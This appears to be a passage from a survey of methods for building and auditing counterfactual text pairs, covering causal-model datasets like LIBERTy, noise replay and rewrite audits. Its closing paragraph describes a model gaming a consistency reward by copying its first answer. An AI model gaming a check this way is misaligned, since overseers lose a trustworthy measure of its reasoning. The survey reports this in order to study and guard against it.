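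Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning*, tested a simpler structure. Their program finds patterns shared by sentences with the same label, such as a word like "cheap" followed later by a noun. GPT-4o suggests phrases that fit the pattern, such as "affordable lobster", and writes a new sentence containing one of them. The new sentence must keep the pattern but belong under another label.

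The researchers trained BERT on sentences that GPT-4o had written with and without these patterns. With 10 labelled Yelp reviews, the patterns raised the F1 score from 0.20 to 0.38. With 170, the version without patterns scored slightly higher, at 0.55 against 0.53, and it had a larger lead on the other two datasets.

The early advantage seems to have come from filtering. The pattern-based sentences went through three filters, while those written without patterns apparently went through none. When Gebreegziabher and colleagues removed the filters, the pattern-based data did worse than plain rewriting, scoring 0.10 against 0.20 with 10 labelled reviews and 0.23 against 0.38 with 70.

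One of the three filters checks that the new sentence still fits its pattern. Adding this filter to the other two raised the score from 0.17 to 0.38 with 10 labelled reviews, and from 0.42 to 0.51 with 70. As in the study of product reviews, the structure was more useful for checking a language model's sentences than for producing them. But the pattern check worked only alongside a GPT-4o filter that verified the new label. Without that filter, it let through sentences that kept the original text and added a part about the new topic, so both labels applied.

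## Texts generated from an explicit causal model

Most of the pipelines described so far start by parsing an existing text, but another approach starts with a set of variables. The designer chooses the variables and how they affect one another, a program sets their values, and a language model turns those values into text. The values behind both texts in a pair are therefore known without parsing.

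*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces three datasets built this way: personal statements from job applicants (which the paper calls CVs), forum posts by patients describing their symptoms, and interviews with nurses about their jobs. The datasets test methods for explaining a classifier, such as one that estimates how much an applicant's gender affected the classifier's rating. Researchers can run the classifier on a pair of CVs that differ in the applicant's gender and compare the actual difference in ratings with the estimate.

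### A job applicant as a set of equations

The CV dataset describes each applicant with eight variables and a quality rating. Gender, race and age group have no causes in the model. All three affect education, and education affects socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering and certificates. Quality depends on education and the last three of those. Every variable is a whole number with its own equation and its own random noise. The equation for certificates, for example, is

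certificates = round(0.15 × (education + experience) + noise)

with the result limited to 0 (none) or 1 (some).

To create an applicant, the program draws the noise, computes the variables in order, picks a persona and a template (both explained below), and records all of this. GPT-4o then writes the statement from the values, persona and template, without seeing the causal graph. To create the counterfactual, the program changes one variable, recomputes everything downstream with the same noise, and has GPT-4o write the statement again from the same persona and template. These are Pearl's three steps, except that abduction requires no inference because the program has already recorded the noise, persona and template.

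One applicant is a 41-year-old Black woman in digital marketing. She has nine years of experience, a high-school education, low socioeconomic status, and no volunteering or certificates. In this example, the intervention gives her a master's degree. The noise values and the original rating in this table are invented, but the equations are real and the noise values are consistent with her profile. Her age group is coded as 1, high school as 0 and a master's degree as 2.

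| Variable | Equation before rounding | Noise | With high school | With a master's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age group + noise | 0.1 | 0.35 → low | 1.25 → medium |
| Work experience | 0.5 × age group + 0.3 × education + noise | 0.2 | 0.7 → 6–10 years | 1.3 → 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status + noise | −0.3 | −0.3 → no | 0.4 → no |
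| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise | 0.1 | 0.25 → no | 0.55 → yes |
| Quality | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise | 0 | 0.3 → not recommended | 1.2 → potential hire |

Changing her education from high school to a master's degree leaves her gender, race and age the same, because education doesn't affect them. Her status rises, she gains a certificate, and her rating goes up. Experience and volunteering also depend on education, but they don't change with the noise values in this example. A token edit that replaced "high school" with "a master's degree" would leave out the certificate and the higher status, and somebody would have to guess the new rating.

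### Why the generator can't pick words at random

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampler normally picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token.

Toker and colleagues use temperature zero because random sampling would add a background variable that the program had not recorded. If GPT-4o wrote the second CV with fresh random sampling, the two texts would differ partly because of the master's degree and partly by chance, and nobody could separate the two effects. In practice, random sampling often produced an entirely new story with few words in common, even when the two prompts differed in only one value.

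At temperature zero, the same values always give the same text, and Toker and colleagues found that different values gave nearly the same generic story. The persona and the template restore variety in a form that the program can record. For a CV, the persona consists of a reason for choosing the career, a professional skill and a family anecdote. The template describes the structure and style of a statement, and Gemini 1.5 Pro derived the templates from 342 real statements. The 990 personas and 1,235 templates allow about 1.2 million different statements for each set of values.

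Both versions of a CV use the same persona and template, so their content is much the same. For example, both versions of the marketing applicant's statement mention that she once paused a family dinner to explain a new testing strategy.

### How well the texts match the variables

In the pair that Toker and colleagues print for this applicant, the intervention raises her socioeconomic status from low to medium. Status affects only volunteering in this model, and volunteering affects quality. Given her education, she would start volunteering only if her noise were at least 0.2, but the average is −0.35. She doesn't volunteer in either version, so her rating can't change.

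The original statement says she succeeded "despite coming from a low socioeconomic background", and the new one credits her "medium socioeconomic background" for her work ethic. But it also adds that she has led teams and made brands more visible. No equation required these changes. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but changing one value in the prompt can still change which word is most likely, and each later word depends on the ones before it.

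A classifier might prefer the second statement because of the leadership, and the measured effect of socioeconomic status would then include that preference. Toker and colleagues accept this because they count GPT-4o as part of the causal model, so whatever it writes is by definition a consequence of the intervention. That is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to train on the pair, because both statements have the same quality label and would teach a classifier to ignore leadership as well as social class.

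Toker and colleagues also had 13 people check a sample of 349 texts and 312 pairs. The annotators looked for each variable's value in the text and rated the writing from 1 to 5. For pairs, a 5 meant that the same person could have written both texts and that the requested change was the only meaningful difference.

| | Nurse interviews | Symptom posts | CVs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values stated or implied in the text | 97.9% | 100% | 84.7% | 94.2% |
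| Fluency | 4.72 | 4.90 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
| Consistency | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Pair rating | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.07 | 4.44 |

The CVs are the weak point because, with eight variables each, a rate of 84.7% means that they have on average more than one value missing or wrong. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive facts, which a study of hiring bias needs most. If the text omits the variable that the intervention changed, the program's record of the change is still exact, but a classifier that reads only the text can't detect the change. A newer model would probably omit fewer values, though nobody appears to have repeated the check with one.

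### Free rewriting compared with matching

The pairs can be used to test free rewriting. Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrites a text with a new value for one variable, and the change in a classifier's output is the estimate of how much that variable affects the classifier. An alternative called matching searches 500 existing texts for the three most similar ones that already have the new value, and uses the classifier's output on those.

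Toker and colleagues compared both estimates with the effect measured on the real pairs, for five classifiers and all three datasets. Free rewriting had an average error of 0.55, where 0 is perfect. The best form of matching, which judges similarity with a model fine-tuned on the same classification task, had an error of 0.34. The other forms had errors between 0.44 and 0.51.

This reverses an earlier result. *CEBaB*, from 2022, is a set of short restaurant reviews in which people edited each test review to change one of four concepts. Gat and colleagues used those human edits as the reference in 2023 and found that free rewriting beat matching. Toker and colleagues think free rewriting did well because people and language models both change as little of the text as possible. If so, a test based on human edits would measure how well a model imitates human editors rather than measuring a causal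 effect.

This is probably partly right, but the setup of the comparison puts free rewriting at a disadvantage. Gemini could not have predicted that a master's degree brings this applicant a certificate, because that link comes from equations the designers made up. Matching uses texts that the same equations produced, so its results reflect those links automatically.

That can't be the whole explanation. In the symptom posts, five of the seven symptoms affect nothing else in the causal model, so the rewriter usually has no consequences to work out. Free rewriting still had its highest error there, 0.67, compared with 0.52 on the CVs. One possible reason is that Gemini edited the existing post, while GPT-4o wrote the reference version from scratch, which also changed incidental wording.

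Two details also make the gap look less general. The similarity model was a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and matching did best by far when the classifier was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, with an error of 0.16 against 0.50 for free rewriting. When GPT-4o was the classifier, the errors were 0.48 for matching and 0.58 for free rewriting, and on the CVs free rewriting did better, at 0.43 against 0.50. Toker and colleagues also used a prompt they describe as the best of four, although their own figures put it third, with an error of 0.57 against 0.54 for the best. This difference is too small to explain the overall result.

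### What the classifiers learned

Because the designers wrote the equations, they can also compute each variable's true effect on the label and compare it with how much a classifier's output changes. Both numbers range from 0 to 2, where 2 means the prediction always switches completely from one class to another. The classifiers DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen2.5 1.5B were fine-tuned on texts from the datasets, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B were only prompted.

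| Dataset and variable | True effect | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses: gender | 1.27 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| Nurses: age | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| Nurses: race | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Nurses: department | 1.23 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| CVs: gender | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| CVs: education | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
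| CVs: experience | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| CVs: certificates | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Fine-tuning recovered some effects well but badly missed others. In the nurse interviews, where the task is to predict whether the nurse will experience violence at work, Qwen2.5 came close to the correct effect for every variable. On the CVs, DeBERTa and T5 learned to use education but largely ignored experience. Education and experience usually go together in this data, so a classifier can get many ratings right by using only one of them.

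GPT-4o reacted weakly to several demographic variables, including the nurse's age and the applicant's gender, even though the prompt for the CVs included an instruction to take demographic information into account. Toker and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages the model from relying on such information. Their figures only partly support this explanation, because GPT-4o reacted more strongly to the nurse's race than the equations specified, and it also reacted weakly to certificates, which developers would have no reason to train it to ignore. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o never saw the labels, so it couldn't learn how much each variable matters in this invented world.

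### Letting a language model supply the equations

Invented numbers, such as 0.15 for the effect of education on certificates, are hard to justify. In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (Bynum and Cho, 2024), the designer draws the causal graph, but the probabilities come from a language model. Bynum and Cho call the result a sequence-driven structural causal model.

Each variable is a sentence with a blank and a fixed list of ways to fill it. In their small example, a person's name and the weather affect whether the person exercises indoors. The language model reads only the sentences for the variable's direct causes, such as "My name is Charlie. The weather outside is cold." It then gives a probability for each way of completing "I owe it to myself to go", which are "to the gym" and "for a run outside". The program rescales these so that they add up to 1:

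P(option) = p(option | causes) / sum of p(each option | causes)

It then picks one at random and moves on to the next variable.

The graph can contradict common sense. Bynum and Cho also ran a version in which going to the gym affects the weather, and GPT-2 (a small 2019 model) produced data with the statistical pattern this graph implies. The designer therefore controls which variables can affect each other, and the language model determines how strong those effects are.

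To generate a counterfactual, the program keeps the background variables and everything else that isn't downstream of the intervention, then redraws the downstream variables with fresh randomness. This is looser than the method in *LIBERTy*, which reuses the recorded noise. If Charlie's marathon time improves in the original and worsens in the counterfactual, the cause may be the gym or just the new random draw. Bynum and Cho avoid this problem in their main experiment by comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of sampled outcomes.

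That experiment uses 14 variables about breast cancer patients, ending with the choice of treatment. Because language models are sensitive to wording, Bynum and Cho wrote ten phrasings for each variable and generated 1,000 datasets per model. In the GPT-2 data, a higher level of PD-L1, a protein found on some tumours, had no effect on average on the probability of choosing a particular pair of drugs. In the Llama 3 8B data, it always raised that probability. Both sets of counterfactuals follow the same graph, but at least one must be medically wrong because the effects differ.

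Using a language model doesn't guarantee realistic cases either. One sample patient takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, for high cholesterol. Bynum and Cho built the data to test statistical methods for estimating treatment effects, which doesn't require medical accuracy. Such an error would matter a great deal in training data for a medical model.

### Replaying the sampler's random choices

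Temperature zero isn't the only way to keep the generator's randomness out of a pair. A program can also let the model sample normally, record the random numbers, and use them again for the second text. The usual technique is the Gumbel-max trick. For each position in the text, the program draws a noise value u for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest value of

log p(token) + u(token)

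If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, the picks follow the model's probabilities exactly.

Suppose the model gives "gold" a probability of 0.6 and "silver" 0.4, and the noise values are 0.2 and 0.5. The scores are −0.31 and −0.42, so the program writes "gold". If an intervention earlier in the text raises the probability of "gold" to 0.7, the same noise gives "gold" again. If the intervention lowers that probability to 0.5, the scores become −0.49 and −0.19, and the word changes to "silver". When the noise is kept the same, the original word can be replaced only by a word that has become more probable relative to it. Sampling with new noise could change the word to "silver" even if "gold" had become more likely.

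In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) changed one token in each answer from Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, then generated the rest again. The new text was closer to the original when they replayed the original sampling noise than when they used fresh noise. This held across 4,000 changes and a range of sampler settings.

Replaying the noise can still change what a text means. In one story, Captain Lyra reaches a magical island, grabs its treasure and loses everything. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed her Maeve and replayed the noise, the story began with the same words, but Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did. The ending changed from sad to happy, so a label for the original ending would be wrong for the new story. This happens partly because the program stores noise by position. If the new text gains a single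 token, all the later noise applies to the wrong places.

The method of Ravfogel and colleagues also works when nobody recorded the noise. It draws noise values that would have made the model write the observed text, then uses them with an altered model. In one test, the researchers edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome and regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new sentences mentioned Rome. Other facts also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding year changed from 1308 to 1108.

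Replay also depends on the choice of sampling procedure, which no data can settle. Many procedures agree on the probability of each token but produce different counterfactuals, much as several causal models fitted the same photographs of young and old people. The Gumbel method is popular because it is simple and tends to preserve the original wording. Generating text at temperature zero avoids the choice, since there is no noise to replay.

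In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) extend replay to an agent that acts on its surroundings. A user asks the agent to configure a 5G network, and the agent issues commands, observes the network's performance and writes a report. The researchers ask what the report would have contained if the user had requested something else, such as fewer users or a different way of sharing capacity.

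The program recorded the language model's noise, so it can replay it. Nobody can record all the conditions in the network, such as interference, so a neural network estimates the hidden ones from the commands and the measured performance. A simulator then shows how the network would have responded to the new commands. In 100 test cases, GPT-4 rated these reports the closest to the true counterfactual 92 times. It rated the reports from running the whole system afresh with the new request closest in only 8 cases, even though that method had access to the "real" network.

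Farzaneh and colleagues could obtain the true counterfactual only because their "real" network was itself a simulation, which they could rerun with the same random seed. The simulator they used for the counterfactuals was a simplified version of the same software. A simulator of a physical network would presumably be less faithful, and the method would lose some of its advantage.

### Exact interventions in an invented world

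The main benefit of starting from variables is that the designer knows exactly what the intervention was and which other variables it changed. There are no parsing errors, and the label comes from an equation. The graph also makes it easy to choose which consequences to allow. In the *LIBERTy* model, race affects the quality rating only through education, so changing an applicant's race may change her education and rating too. That pair is right for measuring race's total effect. For training a fair CV screener, it would make more sense to change only race, keeping education, everything else and the rating the same.

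The labels are only as accurate as the designer's causal model. In the CV equations, more education leads to more work experience at a given age, although years at university usually leave fewer years for a job. Race is coded from 0 to 3, in the order Black, Hispanic, White and Asian, and each step up adds the same amount to education. Toker and colleagues say that the equations need not match the real world, which is right for their purpose, because an explanation should describe whatever the classifier has learned, true or false. But a hiring model trained on these labels would learn the designers' assumptions about race and education.

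The texts are also less natural than human writing. GPT-4o is prompted to mention every variable explicitly, so applicants announce their race, age and socioeconomic status as few real applicants would. Such texts give a classifier few examples of facts that people only hint at. Personas and templates make the stories more varied, but the variables are still stated explicitly.

Toker and colleagues trained the classifiers on single texts and used their pairs only for testing, so the results don't show whether training on the pairs would help. In their table of effects, work experience had little effect on the predictions of DeBERTa and T5. An obvious experiment would be to add training pairs in which experience changes while education stays fixed, which the program could easily produce. If this moved the measured effect of experience closer to its true value of 0.87 without making the other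 measured effects less accurate, it would be unusually clear evidence that counterfactual pairs teach a classifier to use the right feature.

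## Audits of regenerated text: what changes that should not

Even when a program records exactly which variables it changed, the new text may not match the record. In the job applications from Toker and colleagues, about 15% of the variables were missing or wrong. Such mismatches can arise at several points in a pipeline.

Suppose a text reads "After lunch, the nurse gave the patient 5 mg of the drug." The limit is 8 mg, so the label is "within the limit". The intervention raises the dose to 10 mg, so the label should become "over the limit".

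| Fault | How it could appear in this example |
|---|---|
| Wrong parse | The parser records the patient as the person giving the drug, so the new sentence reverses the roles |
| Missing meaning | The representation has no place for tense, and the nurse now "will give" the drug |
| Lost edit | The usual dose is 5 mg, and the generator writes 5 mg again |
| Extra change | The dose is 10 mg, but the nurse now gives it "by mistake" |
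| Machine style | The meaning is right, but the nurse "administered" the "medication", as nurses in generated texts tend to do |
| Wrong label | The text is right, but the program keeps the label "within the limit" |

Some of these faults do more harm than others. When an edit is lost, the two texts in the pair have the same meaning but different labels, so one label is wrong. An extra change leaves both labels correct, but a classifier may learn that "by mistake" signals an overdose. The change of tense may do no harm if the label doesn't depend on it.

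### Faulty parses and faulty answers

*Break, Perturb, Build*, the pipeline that edits question plans, has the most detailed audit. Geva and colleagues had three crowd workers check each sampled question and its answer, and counted the example as valid if at least two approved. Overall, 85% of the sample was valid for DROP, 89% for HotpotQA and 90.3% for IIRC. The rates varied much more between kinds of edit than between datasets. This table leaves out groups with fewer than 40 checked examples.

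| Edit | DROP | HotpotQA | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a yes/no comparison | 97.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Change the type of the last step | 55.1% | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| Swap sum and difference | 79.6% | – | – |
| Swap "both" and "neither" | – | 97.6% | – |
| Swap highest and lowest | 90.2% | 88.5% | – |
| Remove a step | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.4% |

The 85% validity rate for DROP depends on the mix of edits in the sample. Edits that add a yes/no comparison made up about a fifth of the sample but 92% of the generated data. Weighting each type of edit by its frequency in the generated data gives a rate of about 96%. Without the yes/no comparisons, the rate is about 83%. A team could therefore raise its overall validity rate just by generating more of the easiest edit.

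Geva and colleagues examined the plans behind 30 valid and 30 invalid examples for each edit and dataset to see how many errors came from the parser. The plan was correct in 82.0% of the invalid examples for DROP, 82.9% for HotpotQA and 75.5% for IIRC, so most of the errors must have entered at a later step.

Faulty plans also produced 7% to 11% of the valid examples. A plan that omits a minor detail, for instance, can still lead to a sensible question with the right answer. On DROP, these figures imply that about 23% of examples with a faulty plan were invalid, compared with 14% of those with a correct plan. A perfect parser would have reduced the share of invalid examples only from 15% to about 14%. This estimate is rough because the researchers took equal numbers of each kind of edit.

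Badly worded questions and wrong answers probably both contributed to the errors, but the audit doesn't separate them. Some published questions are clumsy, such as "How many adult population does Cunter have?" Answers were also harder to get for some edits than for others. When an edit adds a yes/no comparison, the program compares two numbers it already has, but when an edit changes the last step, a reading model usually has to find new facts in the passage first. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

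### Meaning that the representation leaves out

AMR graphs leave out style and, for the most part, tense, so a generator given only the graph can't determine the original wording. The altered conversations from Ghazarian and colleagues lost verb tenses in this way. A better parser can't fix this, because the graph has no place for the missing information.

One way to preserve tense and tone is to give the generator the original sentence along with the edited graph. But the generator can also copy the old meaning, which makes the edit more likely to be missing from the new text.

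The graph doesn't seem to offset this loss by improving a modern language model's results. In *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on nine tasks, such as translation and paraphrase detection, with and without AMR graphs in the input. Two of the 36 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance alone would produce, with one in favour of the graphs and one against.

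An earlier study reported large gains from the graphs, but its text-only baseline was probably faulty, because it scored only 35.5 on SNLI, where even BERT gets about 91. Nguyen and her co-authors also tested whether the graphs gave the models any new information about who did what to whom, and found that they didn't.

There is little reason to expect a current model to understand a sentence better because someone has parsed it first. But these experiments concern understanding a text. In a pipeline, an explicit graph can still help researchers choose an edit and check whether it happened.

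### Generators that write the familiar sentence

A model can write the wrong text even from a complete and correct structure. In *Logic-Consistency Text Generation from Semantic Parses*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models to describe database queries in English. One query returned, for each country, the number of language entries for Spanish and the highest percentage of speakers. BART-base left out "highest", and BART-large left out both "highest" and "Spanish". Both models wrote fluent questions that did not match the query.

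Omissions like these might be random slips, but generators also make systematic errors in favour of what is common. Liu, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Robustness of Natural Language Generation from Logical Forms*, tested this with tables and short formulas. One table lists a hockey team's games with their dates, scores and attendance. The original formula finds the game with the highest attendance and returns its date:

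hop { argmax { all_rows ; attendance } ; date }

Here, "argmax" picks the row with the largest value in a column, and "hop" reads another column of that row. The researchers swapped the two columns:

hop { argmax { all_rows ; date } ; attendance }

This formula returns the attendance at the latest game, 15,081, but GPT-2 wrote that "the game with the highest attendance was the game played in 2005." Its training data contained many sentences about the highest attendance and few about the latest game. The same tendency to reproduce common patterns made generators more likely to describe doctors comforting athletes than athletes comforting doctors.

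Liu and colleagues wrote 809 edited formulas of this kind and checked 100 outputs by hand for each model. T5 expressed 83% of the ordinary formulas correctly but only 41% of the edited ones, and GPT-2 fell from 71% to 31%. An audit of a generator therefore has to use edited structures, because a pipeline deliberately creates unusual combinations and a test on ordinary formulas would have overstated T5's accuracy on them by a factor of two.

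They tried two remedies together. The first restricts the model's attention, so that while it processes "argmax" it can use only the parts of the formula directly connected to it. The second adds training examples in which a program replaces a column name, such as "attendance", with another, such as "assist", in both the formula and the sentence. (These are token edits, so in this case token edits helped to repair a generator for structural edits.)

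With both remedies, T5 expressed 71% of the edited formulas correctly. On an automatic check, it scored 41.8 with neither remedy, 39.8 with restricted attention alone, 47.8 with the extra data alone, and 59.6 with both. But the text became less natural, because the swapped column names often don't fit their sentences.

A current model would surely do better than T5 and GPT-2 on formulas this short, but larger models also drift towards the usual story when they rewrite longer texts.

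### What free rewriting gets wrong

Free rewriting avoids parser errors and the information lost in converting text to a graph, but the model has to work out for itself what should change. *CoBe*, the benchmark with the example of the surgeon and the broken femur, tests this on 2,377 short scenarios. For each scenario, Raghavan and colleagues list which events must change and which must stay the same. They also check that connecting words such as "because" and "despite" still make sense. A rewrite counts as correct only if it meets every criterion.

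GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%. Gemma 27B, a much smaller model, came close with 48.5%, while Llama 3 8B scored 33.6%. These scores date from spring 2026, and later models may score differently.

Across the models, the most common error was changing events that were not downstream of the intervention. In one scenario, a professor notices that the sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on his way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked what would have happened if he had played music, Gemini wrote that the sky would have been clear. In another scenario, steel with too much carbon becomes brittle and fractures. When asked to rewrite the text as if the steel had not fractured, Claude wrote that it had the right amount of carbon. By Pearl's definition, the steel should still be brittle but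 not fracture.

Part of this gap may come from how people use language. If someone asks what would have happened had the steel not fractured, many listeners will naturally think of better steel. The models may be giving a reasonable answer to a slightly different question. Raghavan and colleagues tried three phrasings and found little difference between them, but none included the rule that earlier events must stay fixed. A team making training data could put that rule in the prompt.

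Some of the criteria are also debatable. In one scenario, the narrator is going to a morning ceremony at a temple, hears that nearby parking fills up early, and leaves home before sunrise. When asked to make parking plentiful, GPT-5.4 Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise. *CoBe* counts this as an error because the ceremony is still in the morning. But the parking seems a good reason to leave that early, so the later departure may not be an error.

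The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, one of the language models under test. It agreed with the majority of three human experts on 77 of 100 rewrites. In 21 of the 23 disagreements, it rejected a rewrite that the experts had accepted. The experts accepted 67 of the 100 rewrites and the judge accepted 48. If the same error rates applied to a model that the judge scored at 54%, the experts would accept about 70% of its rewrites.

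Raghavan and colleagues defend the stricter judge because the experts may have missed errors in chemistry or grammar in some of the disputed cases. The experts were unanimous on only 65 of the 100 rewrites. Even at 70%, nearly a third of the rewrites would be wrong, which is too many for training data without a filter.

An obvious remedy is to give the model a causal graph before it rewrites anything. The models in *CoBe* received only the scenario and the request. A graph would show Gemini that the music has no effect on the weather. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) explicitly adopts the relevant rule: when an intervention changes an action, every variable that the action can't affect keeps its original value. *CoBe* would be a good place to test the idea because it already classifies the causal structure of its scenarios. But a graph may not be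 enough, since GPT-2 had the full formula in its input for the hockey game sentence and still wrote about the highest attendance.

Free rewriting can also change more words than necessary. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) compared ways of reversing the sentiment of film reviews. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, changed a BERT classifier's prediction on 70% of the reviews and altered about 74 tokens per review. Human experts changed the prediction on 81% and altered 29 tokens per review. ChatGPT rated the quality of Llama 2's text slightly higher than that of the experts' (3.14 against 2.96 out of 5), so a filter based on fluency would not have caught the extra changes.

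MICE, a 2021 method that blanks out influential words and fills the gaps, changed the classifier's prediction every time, but it had an advantage because it keeps editing until the prediction changes. The experts' edits changed the prediction 81% of the time. Their edits were probably almost all valid, but using this classifier as a filter would have discarded about one in five.

### Why a rejected example may be valid

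The filter for AMRFact, which trains a detector of factual errors in summaries, was far stricter. Qiu and colleagues generated 141,570 incorrect summaries by editing graphs. Their final dataset has 15,834 examples, half of them incorrect summaries, so the filter kept about 7,917 of the generated summaries (5.6%). The same filter kept 81,270 of FactCC's 1,003,355 examples (8.1%) and 25,258 of Falsesum's 287,884 (8.8%).

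The filter rejects summaries that still follow from the original, but it also rejects those that stray too far from the article. A summary that strays is almost certainly unsupported, so its label is right. The filter's results therefore don't show that 94% of the graph edits failed.

The survival rate also depends on the cut-offs, which Qiu and colleagues chose to make the final detector accurate, not to measure validity. The lower rate for graph edits does not mean they were worse than token edits, because they produced the better detector even without the filter.

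The test for whether a summary still follows from the original can also accept faulty edits. An edited summary passes if it scores below 0.9, so one that scores 0.85 passes even though it probably does follow from the original. If an edit should replace only Hingis's name but also turns the end of her ban into the beginning, the summary is even less likely to follow from the original, so it passes more easily. A team that needs exactly one change has to check for extra changes separately.

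Human labels are not a perfect standard for such filters either. Qiu and colleagues looked at 50 summaries that their detector had accepted but people had labelled as incorrect. They concluded that the human label was wrong in 30% of these cases.

### Running the structure and reading the text back

If the structure is a program or a plan, the pipeline can run it and discard anything that fails. For DROP, *Break, Perturb, Build* produced 65,675 edited questions and found answers for 61,231 of them, or 93%. On IIRC, it found answers for 79%. The checks mostly concern the type and length of an answer, so a wrong date can pass. Among the DROP examples with a changed last step, 45% of those that passed the checks were invalid. Running the plan also doesn't test whether the question expresses it.

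A program can check the new text by parsing it again and comparing the result with the edited structure, as Rafiuddin and colleagues did with the graphs of product reviews. This catches lost edits and many extra changes, but it misses whatever the representation leaves out, such as tense. It also depends on the parser's accuracy. If the parser confuses the nurse with the patient in both sentences, the two graphs will match even though both are wrong.

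Checking keywords takes less work. Shu and colleagues checked that every number and operation in the structure had a matching word in the text, and vice versa. Of BART-large's descriptions of database queries, 91.8% passed this check, but people accepted only 75%. For BART-base, the figures were 76.4% and 22%. People also rejected descriptions for bad grammar, which explains some of the gap.

Liu and colleagues found another reason for it. The check ignored column names, so a sentence about the highest attendance could pass when the formula asked for the latest date. They added the column names and compared both versions of the check with human judgement. The table gives the percentage of edited formulas that each method counted as correctly expressed. Snowball is Shu and colleagues' generator.

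| Generator | People | Keyword check | Keyword check with column names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 31 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| T5 | 41 | 70.6 | 41.8 |
| Snowball | 52 | 82.9 | 51.9 |
| T5 with both remedies | 71 | 72.7 | 59.6 |

The original check missed the element the researchers had edited, and it overestimated the first three generators by about 30 points. With column names, it came within 3 points of the human figure for each of them. The revised check was too strict for the improved T5, possibly because it requires exact words. One of the researchers' own reference sentences uses "spectators" for the column "attendance", and an exact match on column names would reject it.

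### Rewriting twice

Some unintended changes are so regular that a second rewrite can cancel them. For example, GPT-4o corrects typos even when the prompt asks for one specific change and nothing else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) encountered this in *RATE* while studying how much a single property of a text, such as its length or sentiment, affects its score from a reward model. Reward models score a language model's answers during training.

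In one test, they added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to begin with a consonant, and the errors disappeared. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points:

−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

The first letter shouldn't matter, so the difference must come from the typing errors. GPT-4o next rewrote the rewrite to begin with a vowel again. This version had no typing errors either, and its score was −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer:

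−5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero however many typing errors the researchers added, while the estimate from one rewrite became steadily worse. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60 in total.

The same idea works for training data. A team can pair a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, rather than with the original, so that both texts have the same tidy spelling. When the edits are made to a structure instead, regenerating the original from its unedited structure serves the same purpose.

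Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. First, the unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Second, the effect of these changes on the score must simply add to the effect of the property under study. The first assumption matters most for training pairs. If GPT-4o adds exclamation marks when it makes a review positive and removes them when it makes one negative, the second rewrite won't cancel the difference. A classifier could then learn to treat exclamation marks as a sign of a positive review.

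Individual pairs can be wrong even when the average over a large set is correct, because an extra detail in one text may balance a missing detail in another. Rewriting a text twice also gives the model a second chance to drop details, and the second rewrite can't restore what the first dropped, such as a film's name.

### Undoing the change

A second rewrite can also serve as a test, because reversing a change should bring back the original. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reasoning. A model answers a question, then a version with one fact changed, and finally a version with that fact changed back. The model is consistent if its first and last answers agree, so the test doesn't require knowing any correct answers.

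On grade-school maths problems, most of the small models in the study were accurate more often than they were consistent, while on short Python functions the reverse was generally true. Lin and colleagues also used the test as a filter, having the model retry until its first and last answers matched. This took about four attempts on average and improved accuracy on altered problems.

The last answer can be correct even when the middle one is wrong, although Lin and colleagues argue that it depends on the middle one being correct. Suppose Mia has 5 apples and buys 3, so she has 8. If she had bought 6, she would have 11. A model that wrongly answers 12 to the second question can still answer 8 to the third, because the third question repeats the first. In training data, the middle answer is the new label, so the test may miss an error in that label.

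The test is also easy to cheat when it is used as a training reward. The model can see its first answer while writing its last, so it can learn to repeat the first. Lin and colleagues recommend stopping training early or running the three steps separately, which takes more compute.

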